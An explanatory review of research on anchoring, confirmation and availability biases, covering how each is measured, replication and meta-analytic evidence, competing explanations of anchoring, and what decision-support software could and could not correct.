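# Anchoring, confirmation and availability biases in judgement, and whether decision-support systems can counteract them

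## The three biases, how they are measured and what a decision aid can change

Three patterns of error are common in human judgement: anchoring, in which people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen; confirmation bias, in which they favour evidence for what they already believe; and availability bias, in which they think an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Psychologists have studied these biases since the 1960s and 1970s, mostly in laboratories, and have tried to reduce them for almost as long. Early attempts relied on teaching and warnings. More recent ones use decision-support systems, which are software that selects, arranges or analyses information for the person making the decision. Whether such software can help depends on what counts as a bias and when the bias enters a judgement.

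### Shortcuts and errors

An anchor is a number or first impression that a person meets before making a judgement. A shopper who sees a used car listed at £9,000 will probably value it more highly than one who sees it listed at £7,000, and the gap between their valuations is the anchoring effect. An anchor can also be a person's own half-finished calculation. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), the article that made anchoring and availability widely known, describes people who start from such a calculation and adjust it too little.

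Confirmation bias, as Nickerson (1998) used the term in *Confirmation Bias*, means seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to an existing belief. A coffee drinker who clicks on every article in praise of coffee shows selective exposure, a preference for information that agrees with one's view. If the same person then hunts for flaws in the one study that found harm, that is biased assimilation, which means rating evidence of the same quality as stronger when it agrees. Nickerson restricted the term to selectivity that people do not notice in themselves, so a defence lawyer who knowingly presents one side is not showing the bias. Even so, Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, listed ten separate effects that researchers have filed under the term, from the questions people ask to the things they remember, and there is no reason to expect one remedy to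 work on all ten.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of someone who estimates the risk of heart attack in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. They also noted that a driver who passes an overturned car thinks accidents more likely for a while.

A heuristic is a shortcut that works most of the time. Tversky and Kahneman compared it to judging distance by sharpness. Nearer objects usually look sharper, but in poor visibility everything blurs and people overestimate distances. Availability works similarly, because people generally recall frequent events faster than rare ones. It fails when something else, such as fame or recency, makes an example easy to recall.

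A bias is the error that results from a heuristic, or mental shortcut. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) defined it as a deviation from an objective standard. The deviation also has to be systematic. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased, while one that varies randomly around the true weight is only noisy. Hahn and Harris pointed out that every heuristic must, by definition, err somewhere, so researchers can present the same finding as good news or bad. The practical worry for anyone building a decision aid is that suppressing a shortcut everywhere also loses the many cases where it was right.

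### Standards of comparison

One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows how much the choice of standard matters. They gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. A person can multiply only the first few numbers in that time and must guess the rest, so the descending order gives a higher starting point. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order.

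The difference between the two groups' estimates shows a clear anchoring effect. Both groups guessed far too low, but the students with the higher anchor came slightly closer to the correct answer. A decision aid that brought everyone's estimate to 512 would therefore have removed the anchoring effect but made the answers less accurate.

Often nobody knows the true answer, and then probability theory can supply a standard by fixing how far the evidence should move a person. Tversky and Kahneman's example is an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third the other. At the start, "mostly red" and "mostly white" are equally likely. A red ball is twice as likely to come from a mostly red urn (2/3 against 1/3), so each red draw doubles the odds on "mostly red" and each white draw halves them:

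- 4 red and 1 white: 2⁴ ÷ 2¹ = 8, so the odds are 8 to 1
- 12 red and 8 white: 2¹² ÷ 2⁸ = 16, so the odds are 16 to 1

Most people feel that the first sample is stronger evidence because four out of five looks more lopsided than twelve out of twenty. The number 2 in this calculation is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An observation with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's belief in the hypothesis. Nickerson used these terms to describe one form of confirmation bias, in which people ask how well the evidence fits their own hypothesis but forget to ask how well it would fit the alternative.

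Showing that a judgement has shifted is much easier than showing that it is wrong. An experimenter can detect a shift by randomly assigning people to two groups and varying one thing they see. Showing an error also requires an agreed right answer, because some shifts are sensible. For example, the asking price of a used car provides some information about the car, so a buyer has reason to consider it.

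People can also err by not shifting their judgement when they should. Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. One group learnt that 70 of the 100 people in the pool were engineers, and the other learnt that 30 were. The two groups gave practically the same answers. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, their odds on "engineer" for any given sketch should have differed by a factor of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or about 5.4.

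Beliefs about politics or medicine are harder to judge right or wrong. A person with good grounds for a view has some reason to suspect a study that contradicts it, and *The skeptical import of motivated reasoning* (2023) argues that biased assimilation and extra scrutiny of unwelcome evidence need not be irrational. Ayton and Pascoe (1995), in *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?*, reviewed the broader complaint that some evidence for biases comes from unsuitable tasks and standards. Hahn and Harris added that demonstrating an error does not show how much harm it does. Some experiments of the 1960s measured how much people lost by departing from the best possible answer, and the loss tended to be small. These objections are strongest against confirmation bias. They are weaker against anchoring on a number that people have watched come up at random, since it is hard to see how such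 a number could be evidence of anything.

### Effect sizes and the published record

Researchers measure these shifts in different units, such as pounds, minutes, percentages and rating points. To compare them, they often convert each shift to an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual answers). Suppose people guess how long a journey takes, averaging 60 minutes after a high anchor and 50 after a low one, and the standard deviation within each group is 20 minutes. Then d = (60 − 50) ÷ 20 = 0.5. If the guesses follow a bell curve, the average person in the high-anchor group guesses higher than about 69% of the low-anchor group. With a standard deviation of 50 minutes, the same ten-minute gap gives a d of 0.2.

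By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels have little to do with practical importance. If everyone's estimates of a journey time agreed to within a couple of minutes, a two-minute shift could give a d of 1 while making little practical difference. d also contains no information about the true length of the journey.

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies, usually giving larger studies more weight, and estimates how much the results vary between studies. Its average depends on which studies researchers can find, so it is inflated by publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones. May, in *Bias in Science*, traced part of the problem to researchers' wish for a story that will survive peer review. Small studies make it worse because they often get published only if they find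 a large effect, sometimes by luck. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers file their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before they collect data. This makes it harder to hide a failure or to search the results for something that worked.

### The stages of a judgement

Averages of this kind do not show where in a judgement the bias arose. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of research on how wishes affect conclusions, distinguishes between selecting new information, evaluating it, retrieving memories and, as a final step, updating beliefs. It helps to add a stage for information people receive without looking for it, and to treat the final step as the answer they give, which makes five stages.

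A couple who want to buy a house by a river, for example, have to judge the chance of a flood in the next ten years. The stages overlap in practice, and people go back and forth between them.

| Stage | The couple | Biases that can enter | What an aid could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information arrives | The seller mentions "one flood in a century" | Anchoring; availability, through vivid news | Filtering could delay the seller's figure or put an official flood map first |
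| Information is sought | They search for reasons to feel safe | Confirmation bias (selective exposure); anchoring | A search tool could rank opposing evidence higher; training could teach them to look for it |
| Evidence is weighed | They set a neighbour's story against an insurer's report | Confirmation bias (biased assimilation) | A warning could flag one-sided reading; a prompt could ask why they might be wrong |
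| Memories are recalled | They think of floods they have seen or heard of | Availability; anchoring; confirmation bias | A display of past flood records could stand in for memory |
| An answer is given | They settle on a percentage | Anchoring | Advice could supply a second estimate; feedback could correct later ones |

Anchoring has more than one row because researchers explain it in more than one way. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Soll and colleagues described another explanation, in which the anchor leads people to look for and remember facts that fit it. For example, a couple who have heard "once in a century" think of dry winters. If that is what happens, urging them to adjust further at the end comes late, because the facts they are considering are already one-sided.

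The evidence for confirmation bias is stronger at some stages of judgement than at others. Hutmacher and colleagues judged it clearest when people weigh evidence. People also prefer to read what agrees with them, but the strength of this preference varies widely between studies, and some people seek out opposing views in order to rebut them. The effect on memory is small on average. Researchers disagree about the final stage, when people revise their beliefs. Some have found that people do this more readily for welcome news, while critics attribute the finding to a statistical artefact of the experimental design. Another proposal is that wishes don't affect the revision itself and that all the distortion happens earlier. If so, an aid that corrected how people search for and weigh evidence would leave little to correct at the final stage.

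Availability bias occurs when people recall examples, but those examples come from what they saw or read earlier. Tversky and Kahneman thought that seeing a house on fire probably affects a person's sense of the risk more than reading about a fire in the local paper. Software that changes what people see might therefore change what they later recall, but it cannot remove what they already remember.

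Advice is meant to improve a person's judgement, but a recommended figure can act as an anchor like any other. A system that has learnt its user's preferences carries another risk. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of how people use AI advice, warns that an adviser designed to suit those preferences can create an echo chamber.

### Changing the person or changing the environment

Debiasing is any intervention meant to reduce a bias. In *Debiasing* (1982), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff compared it to engineers' destructive testing, because researchers put a bias under strain to learn when it fails, and judgement improves when it does. Fischhoff also distinguished biases that lie in the person from biases that lie in the task, and Soll and colleagues built their guide on that distinction. An intervention can change the decision maker, through teaching, or the environment where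 the decision is made.

Soll and colleagues used saving for retirement as their running example. Many people put it off partly because they think investments grow in a straight line. A teacher can explain compound interest to them. An employer can instead show them a graph of how their savings would grow, which changes the environment so that they think better. Or the employer can let them commit now to saving part of their future pay rises, which works around their thinking without changing it. Soll and colleagues did not count merely supplying new facts as debiasing, since people may already be doing their best with the facts they have. This makes studies of filtering software harder to interpret, because users' answers may improve with better information while the bias stays just as strong.

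*Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* (Maule and Maule, 2016) summarises the psychologist Hal Arkes's scheme for sorting errors by their cause. Some errors come from a poor strategy, and higher stakes or a duty to justify the choice may correct them. Others come from how people perceive gains and losses, and for these Arkes suggested looking at the problem in terms of both. Availability is one of the errors of association, in which whatever a person meets first influences what comes to mind next. Rewards and warnings do little against these errors. Arkes thought it more promising to have people consider the opposite by thinking of reasons why their first judgement could be wrong.

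Richard Larrick, another researcher on debiasing, divided the remedies into motivational, cognitive and technological ones, according to *Is it time we get real?*, a review of data tools for teachers. Maule and Maule reported his cautions that incentives help only people who already know a better method, and that a single technique may not correct a bias with several causes.

Decision-support systems mostly change the environment, and they do so at the moment of choice. Maule and Maule called such help "just in time", as opposed to "just in case" education that people may have forgotten by the time they need it. The simplest forms are decision trees and checklists on a screen. *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA* describes a more elaborate program for patients, whose designers tested ways of steering each patient's attention to the options that fit the patient's own values.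 Search engines that reorder results and programs that recommend a diagnosis are also decision-support systems.

Tools that widen what people consider show some promise. In a study that Soll and colleagues recounted, business students listed their aims in choosing a summer internship and then saw a master list compiled from other people's answers. The average student ticked 15 aims as relevant but had thought of only about half of them unaided. But people are bad at noticing what a tool leaves out. In an experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues, cited by Maule and Maule, people shown a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start were largely insensitive to missing information. If a tool filters information, its users may struggle to tell whether it has hidden a misleading number or a vital one.

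## Estimates made after seeing an arbitrary number

Hiding a misleading number from people is useful only if the number would have influenced their judgement. The best-known evidence of such influence comes from a wheel-of-fortune experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in their 1974 article.

### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries among the members of the United Nations. Before each question, they spun a wheel to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* reports that the experimenters had secretly rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25% among people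 who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Payments for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman told participants to work from the number on the wheel, so the experiment doesn't show that participants would have started there by choice. They also reported no estimates from people who hadn't seen a number, so it's unclear whether seeing 10 lowered estimates, seeing 65 raised them, or both.

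In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, added the missing group, which made estimates without first seeing an anchor. They gave 156 students at the University of California, Berkeley, questionnaires about 15 uncertain quantities. They used the answers from the group without anchors, called the calibration group, to set two anchors per question. The low anchor was at the 15th percentile, meaning that about 15% of the calibration group had guessed lower, and the high anchor was at the 85th. Other students judged whether each quantity was more or less than one of the anchors before estimating it. Every anchor was therefore a number that some students might have come up with themselves. Converting the answers to percentiles of the calibration group also let the researchers pool questions with different units, such as miles and numbers of babies.

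One question asked for the length of the Mississippi River. The anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles, and the median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles. The anchoring index expresses the gap between the estimates as a share of the gap between the anchors:

- Anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)
- Mississippi: (1,500 − 300) ÷ (2,000 − 70) = 1,200 ÷ 1,930 ≈ 0.62

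An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the United Nations question, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

The calibration group's median was 800 miles, so each anchor's effect can be calculated separately. The low anchor was 730 miles below that median and lowered the typical answer by 500 miles (0.68 of the distance). The high anchor was 1,200 miles above it and raised the typical answer by 700 miles (0.58). *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) gives the river's length as about 2,320 miles, so the high anchor brought people closer to the truth, as in the multiplication experiment. A filter that removed both numbers would therefore have helped the low-anchor group and hurt the high-anchor group.

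The index is easy to interpret, but it depends heavily on the anchors the experimenter picks. If the high anchor had been 20,000 miles and the answers had stayed the same, the index would have dropped to 0.06. The index also doesn't account for how much individual answers vary, so researchers who combine many studies mostly use d or a correlation instead.

### A replication with smaller gaps and larger effect sizes

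*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated four of the 1995 questions for the Many Labs project. They were about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. The project tested 6,344 people in 36 samples, 27 in laboratories and 9 online. Anchoring was among the largest of the 13 effects studied, and it appeared both inside and outside the US.

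Klein and colleagues stated the anchor as a fact, for example that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, whereas the original study asked people to compare the quantity with the anchor. Because the statements were true, people had some reason to use them. The replication is therefore strong evidence that numbers shift estimates, but weaker evidence that the shift is a mistake.

Klein and colleagues also reported larger effect sizes than the original study, although the raw gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers was smaller on all four questions. This discrepancy arises partly because the original effect size was an average correlation across 15 questions, while the replication calculated a separate effect size for each of its four.

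The other likely reason is a narrower spread of answers, which raises d. For example, a gap of 1,000 miles with a standard deviation of 1,000 miles gives a d of 1, but a gap of 600 miles with a standard deviation of 400 miles gives a d of 1.5. Telling people that a distance is more than a certain figure rules out every answer below it, which probably narrowed the spread. Jacowitz and Kahneman do not seem to have published the standard deviations needed to check this.

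The size of the effect varied between samples more than chance would explain, and Klein and colleagues suspected that participants in some samples knew more about Everest or Chicago. They also had to revise their planned analysis because the anchoring answers were so erratic. These problems cast little doubt on the effect itself, but they are reasons not to treat any single d as the size of anchoring.

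### Average effects across studies

The largest synthesis so far is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, in which Schley and Weingarten collected 2,601 effect sizes. The 1,280 that compared high with low anchors had an average of g = 0.825. Hedges' g is d with a small correction for small samples. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who sees a high anchor guesses higher than about 80% of those who see a low one. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect remained large after they allowed for it. In an earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, they described the reduction as small.

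Results varied a great deal around the average, and about 94% of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, or none, when the number was random, when it measured something other than the quantity being estimated, or when people came across it without comparing it with anything. Effects were also smaller when researchers paid people for accuracy or used debiasing interventions.

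Comparisons of this kind can mislead, because studies that pay participants may differ from other studies in more than payment. Schley and Weingarten therefore varied payment and other features directly in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*. Debiasing again reduced anchoring, as did making the anchor less informative about the answer. Anchoring increased when the anchors were more extreme or when people had to do a second mental task at the same time. Incentives had little or no effect.

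The experiment provides better evidence on incentives, and it agrees with what Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974. The older evidence is also limited. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) pooled data from 21,359 participants in 96 studies, but only 694 of them had been paid for accurate estimates. Organisations therefore have little evidence that high stakes will stop anchors from influencing their staff.

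*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 experiments in which 8,549 people set damages or prison terms in mostly hypothetical cases. Legal professionals and law students, who made up about a quarter of the participants, anchored slightly less than lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some legal anchors are informative, such as the sum that a plaintiff demands, which may reflect how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Others are irrelevant to the case, such as the damages awarded on a television court show or the cost of renovating a courtroom. Compared with no anchor, irrelevant numbers had an average effect of d = 0.52 and relevant ones 0.59. The difference is surprisingly small, though few of the studies used either type. In one line of experiments that Bystranowski and colleagues reviewed, participants' answers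 shifted towards a prosecutor's demand even when they knew the demand was random.

The evidence on prices is more mixed. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, and those with higher digits offered more. A Swedish study found the same effect for five of six products. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis used random numbers from a computer and found no effect for any of six products. Yoon and colleagues varied these procedures with 392 students to find out why the results differed. They found clear anchoring under every procedure, with effects near the middle of the range reported earlier, and the procedures did not explain the conflict. The effect did depend on how much the anchors overlapped with the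 prices people had in mind, and it was weaker for anchors far outside that range.

*Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept to give it up. The average correlation between anchor and price was 0.27, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.55. The correlation was 0.21 for openly random anchors and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the product. Effects also tended to be smaller in more recent studies, which often happens when a field's first results were large by chance. Incentives made no clear difference either.

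| Judgements | What the researchers compared | Average effect | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | High and low anchors | g = 0.825 | Still large |
| Damages and prison terms | An anchor and no anchor | d = 0.58 | d = 0.40 |
| Damages and prison terms | High and low anchors | d = 0.91 | d = 0.62 |
| Buying and selling prices | Anchor and stated price | r = 0.27 | No correction applied |

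The two legal rows show why the harm is easy to overstate. Comparing high with low anchors adds together two effects in opposite directions, while a person in real life usually meets one number. The corrected figure of 0.40, less than half the headline figure of 0.91, is a better guide to how far a single number might shift a judgement in court.

### Numbers in the background

In all these experiments, people had to pay attention to the anchor and usually to compare it with the answer. Some researchers have made the stronger claim that any number in view is enough to anchor an estimate. In studies of incidental anchoring, the number appears in the background, as when people judge the price of a meal at a restaurant called either Studio 17 or Studio 97. In studies of subliminal anchoring, it appears too briefly for people to notice.

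Claims that incidental numbers influence estimates have replicated poorly. A 2008 study reported incidental anchoring, but a replication of one of its experiments with a much larger sample found no effect. In 2020 Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo also failed to reproduce the influence of incidental numbers on price estimates. Röseler and other researchers failed twice to replicate a subliminal anchoring effect from 2006, in preregistered studies with large samples. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* lists incidental numbers among the conditions with reduced or null effects.

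The risky numbers are those that a person considers as a possible answer, such as an asking price, last year's budget or a forecast from an AI system. A decision aid therefore probably does not need to remove every other number from the screen.

### Five explanations

It is also useful for the designer of a decision aid to know how anchoring works, because different mechanisms need different remedies. A person estimating the length of the Mississippi, for example, might find any figure from 500 to 1,500 miles believable.

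The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. The person considers 70 miles, finds it too short, and keeps adding distance until they reach a believable figure, near 500. Someone who starts at 2,000 works downwards and stops near 1,500. Both stop at the edge of the believable range nearest their starting number, instead of its middle.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this idea into a formula. A person makes jumps of a fixed size with a fixed pause before each one, up to some maximum number of jumps:

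- Adjustment after t seconds = jump size × number of pauses completed by then
- Once the person has made the maximum number of jumps, adjustment = jump size × maximum number

With jumps of 100 miles, pauses of two seconds and a maximum of five jumps, a person's estimate has moved 200 miles from the anchor after five seconds and 500 miles after ten. More time makes no difference after that. The model therefore predicts that people who have to answer quickly will stay closer to the anchor.

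According to the selective accessibility account, an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, as with the house buyers who thought of dry winters. People may reject an anchor of 2,000 miles, but the facts they recalled while considering it are still fresh when they make their own estimate. This resembles confirmation bias, since people first test the anchor by looking for evidence that supports it. Prompting them to consider the opposite would be a natural remedy.

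Under scale distortion, which Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012, an anchor changes how people translate an impression into a number but not the impression itself. Someone who has just considered 70 miles still thinks of the Mississippi as "very long", but a figure like 300 miles now sounds very long. This fits well with an experiment by Chapman and Bornstein, in which higher demands from plaintiffs raised the damages people awarded without changing how serious they thought the injury was. If this account is right, a decision aid could avoid the problem by asking for the judgement in another form. However, the account cannot explain why a doctor would stick to a first diagnosis, because a diagnosis has no numerical scale.

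In Lee and Morewedge's account, noise, meaning the uncertainty or scatter in a person's sense of a quantity, amplifies anchoring but does not create it. Someone who knows geography might accept only distances between 900 and 1,100 miles. If they stop adjusting at the edge of that range nearest the anchor, their estimates from a low and a high anchor will differ by 200 miles. For someone who accepts 500 to 1,500 miles, the difference is 1,000. Good information would then reduce anchoring even if people still stopped at the nearest edge.

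Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman argued in 2018 that anchoring can be a sensible use of limited time and effort. Suppose a person's starting point is 400 miles off, each step of thought halves the remaining error, and a step is worth the time and effort only if it removes more than 60 miles of error. The first step removes 200 miles and the second removes 100, but a third would remove only 50. The person therefore does best to stop after two steps, even though the remaining 100-mile error looks like a bias.

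A simpler possible explanation is that people take the anchor as a hint. An experimenter who asks whether a river is longer than 2,000 miles presumably had a reason to pick that figure. This would explain why relevant anchors affect estimates more than random ones, and why the estimates of people who know little about a topic move furthest. It doesn't easily explain why random numbers still have an effect, unless people mistake them for information. In one experiment by Chapman and Johnson, 34% of participants said they considered their social security number informative, but the researchers got mixed results when they checked whether those people anchored more.

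### Testing the explanations

Selective accessibility has fared worst of the proposed explanations. In 2019 Harris and colleagues reported several failures to replicate one of its key results. Bahník later found that anchors do not activate examples associated with their value, although the theory depends most on this step. Röseler and colleagues regard the model as falsified, and the results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also fit rival models better. Bahník has separately reported anchoring without scale distortion, so scale distortion cannot explain every case.

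Insufficient adjustment seemed to be a better supported explanation because, in an earlier experiment on price negotiation, participants wrote down every step of their thinking and moved steadily away from the anchor in ever smaller steps. But Röseler and colleagues later tested its prediction about time in four preregistered studies with a total of 898 people.

| Task | Time limit | Did anchoring occur? | Did less time increase it? |
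|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in the lengths of rivers | Two minutes for the whole task, or none | Yes | No |
| Marking distances between cities on a line | 4 to 22 seconds per question | Mixed; on average the effect reversed | No |
| Choosing between two counts of a letter in a grid | Varied per question | No | No |
| Answering questions from the 1995 study | Varied per question | Yes | No |

In the river study, the anchors were half or twice the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer for rivers with high anchors than for those with low anchors, although the true lengths were about equal. The time limit cut the median duration from 266 to 124 seconds. The anchoring effect was hardly larger in the hurried group (d = 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.38). Röseler and colleagues had planned the study to detect a difference of 0.5, and the interval excludes a difference that large.

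In the city study, where the anchor appeared as a mark on the line participants had to click, raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. Röseler and colleagues could not say for certain why. The result matters for interface design because a suggested value marked on a slider may not have the same effect as one given in text.

None of the four studies rules out adjustment. People in a hurry may adjust faster instead of stopping earlier. In the city study, everyone had to answer in the last two seconds, whatever the time limit, so the pressure at the moment of answering was the same. Röseler and colleagues concluded that researchers should discard the current version of the model, but they still considered adjustment the most promising family of theories.

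Schley and Weingarten found more support for adjustment, since a combination of adjustment and noise best explained the results of their preregistered experiment. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Röseler and colleagues tested one prediction about timing, while Schley and Weingarten compared a wider set of conditions. For example, Schley and Weingarten found more anchoring when people had a second task to do, which fits the idea that adjusting takes effort. That finding is uncertain, however, because a 2022 replication project that Röseler led found that mental load made no difference.

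Lieder and colleagues found that people leaned more on anchors when they were penalised for taking longer, but the task was so unlike the usual ones that Röseler and colleagues questioned whether the result counts as anchoring. The weak effect of incentives is also hard for the theory to explain. If people stop thinking when further thought is no longer worthwhile, paying them more for accuracy should make them think longer.

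The noise explanation currently has the best support, partly because it is a modest claim. In Schley and Weingarten's experiment, people who said they knew more about a topic anchored less, plausibly because they were less uncertain. It is still unclear whether people reach the edge of their believable range in a series of steps. This evidence favours decision aids that give people relevant facts over ones that give them more time, although no experiment described here has compared the two directly.

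### Measuring one person's susceptibility

A program could test how easily each user is anchored, then protect the more susceptible users more or correct each person's estimates by the right amount. This would work only if people who stayed close to the anchor on one question also did so on the next.

Researchers score susceptibility to anchoring in several ways. One score divides the distance from the anchor to the estimate by the distance from the anchor to the true value. If the true value is 5 and the anchor is 6, an estimate of 5.1 scores 0.9 and an estimate of 5.6 scores 0.4, so the person who answered 5.6 looks more susceptible.

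Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, scored 9,825 people in 41 studies on their susceptibility to anchoring. The average correlation between a person's scores on two questions was about 0.13, which means the two scores share less than 2% of their variation (0.13 squared). Knowing how strongly an anchor affected someone's estimate of a river's length therefore barely helps predict how strongly another will affect their estimate of a house's price.

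Asking more questions helps, but slowly. The standard formula for the reliability of a test with k questions and an average correlation r between them is k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r). Using the unrounded correlation of 0.126:

- 6 questions, the median in these studies: reliability of about 0.46
- 17 questions: about 0.7, a common minimum for research
- 63 questions: about 0.9, which testers often want before they make decisions about individuals

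Few users would answer 63 questions about rivers and telephones before using a piece of software, and a longer test might still measure the wrong thing. If all the anchors are too high, people who generally guess high will give answers close to them and appear susceptible, even if they ignored the anchors. Röseler and colleagues found this problem in most of the studies with consistent scores. In the study with the highest consistency, participants priced three hotels at once after seeing a single anchor, so it is not surprising that their answers were consistent.

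Anchoring can have a large average effect and still be hard to measure in individuals. If an anchor shifts everyone's estimate by about 200 miles, the average effect is obvious, but people hardly differ in how much they are affected. The differences that remain come largely from other things, such as who happens to know the answer. A person's susceptibility might also change from moment to moment, or there may be no such trait. Röseler and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. Earlier reports that link anchoring to intelligence or personality therefore deserve suspicion, and many have not held up in later work.

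Scores for taking advice are more consistent. In those studies, people make an estimate, receive advice and then revise their estimate. Researchers calculate the weight on advice, which is how far people move toward the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate. But the advice and the first estimate are both anchors, so a low score could mean that a person resists outside numbers or that they cling to their own. A program could use the score to predict how a user will respond to its recommendations, but not to diagnose a general susceptibility to anchoring.

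Software that adapts to a user's supposed bias would thus adapt mostly to noise. If it subtracted a personal correction from each estimate, it would often push people who had not been anchored away from a good answer. Adapting to the situation is more defensible. Without a personality test, a program can record whether the user has already seen a figure, how extreme it was and how much the user claims to know about the topic. These are better predictors than the user's past scores.

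## How people choose and judge evidence on what they already believe

People's existing beliefs can affect which questions they ask, what they choose to read and how highly they rate the evidence they find. Psychologists have studied each of these forms of confirmation bias with different experiments. A decision aid cannot hide these beliefs from its user the way it can hide an asking price.

### Testing a hypothesis

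*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes a famous experiment on how people test their own ideas. Wason told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each proposal, the experimenter said whether the set obeyed the rule. Participants announced the rule when they felt sure of it, and could carry on if they were wrong.

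People often start with a guess such as "numbers going up in twos" and try sets that fit it:

- 8, 10, 12: obeys the rule
- 20, 22, 24: obeys the rule
- 1, 3, 5: obeys the rule

The actual rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Every set that goes up in twos also fits this rule, so someone who tries only such sets will always hear "yes" and think the guess is right. Trying 1, 2, 10 would expose the mistake, because that set breaks the guessed rule but still gets a "yes". Only 6 of the 29 participants found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Another 13 announced one wrong rule, 9 announced two or more, and 1 never reached a conclusion.

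Wason thought that people were failing to look for evidence against their ideas. Klayman and Ha (1987) argued instead that people follow a positive test strategy, examining cases they expect to have the property in question, and that this is often a sensible way to find out whether an idea is wrong.

The strategy fails in Wason's puzzle because the guess is narrower than the real rule. If the real rule were "going up in twos" and the guess were "ascending order", a set that fits the guess, such as 1, 2, 10, would get a "no" and refute it. A set that breaks the guess, such as 6, 4, 2, would get the "no" that the person expected, so they would learn nothing.

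Positive tests are especially useful when the property is rare. For example, suppose a factory makes 1,000 lamps a day, and 20 of them are faulty. An engineer suspects that the faulty lamps are exactly the 20 made by one old machine. In fact, only 10 of that machine's lamps are faulty, and the other 10 faulty lamps are among the remaining 980.

- Inspecting one lamp from the old machine exposes the error if the lamp works: 10 ÷ 20 = 50%
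- Inspecting one lamp from another machine exposes it if the lamp is faulty: 10 ÷ 980 ≈ 1%

The engineer does far better by checking the lamps that ought to be faulty, even though this looks like a search for confirmation.

People can also look for counterexamples when the task prompts them to. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* describes experiments from 1989 in which students tried to disconfirm a hypothesis when they only had to assess it rather than discover the rule themselves.

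Wason's puzzle is good evidence that people test ideas narrowly, but weak evidence that they protect their beliefs, because his participants had no reason to care whether the numbers went up in twos. A positive test can also produce an unwelcome answer. For example, someone who thinks a new colleague is an extravert might ask, "Do you enjoy parties?" and be told no.

### Choosing what to read

People can usually tell from an article's headline which side it will take, so their choice of what to read is a better test of whether they favour their own beliefs. In a typical experiment on selective exposure, participants make a decision or state an opinion, for example on whether the defendant in a mock trial is guilty, and then choose from a list of article titles, half of which support their view.

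In 2009 Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined 91 studies of this kind with just under 8,000 participants. The average preference for agreeable information was d = 0.36. They used a constant of 1.81 to convert between d and an odds ratio:

- Odds ratio = e^(0.36 × 1.81) ≈ 1.92

When people must choose between an item that supports their view and one that opposes it, they pick the supporting item about 66% of the time (1.92 ÷ 2.92). In some of the studies, however, participants could pick as many items as they liked, and there the same odds ratio of 1.92 means a milder imbalance. Someone who read half of the opposing articles would read about 66% of the supporting ones, so supporting articles would make up only 57% of their reading. The average participant still read a good deal of opposing material in both kinds of study.

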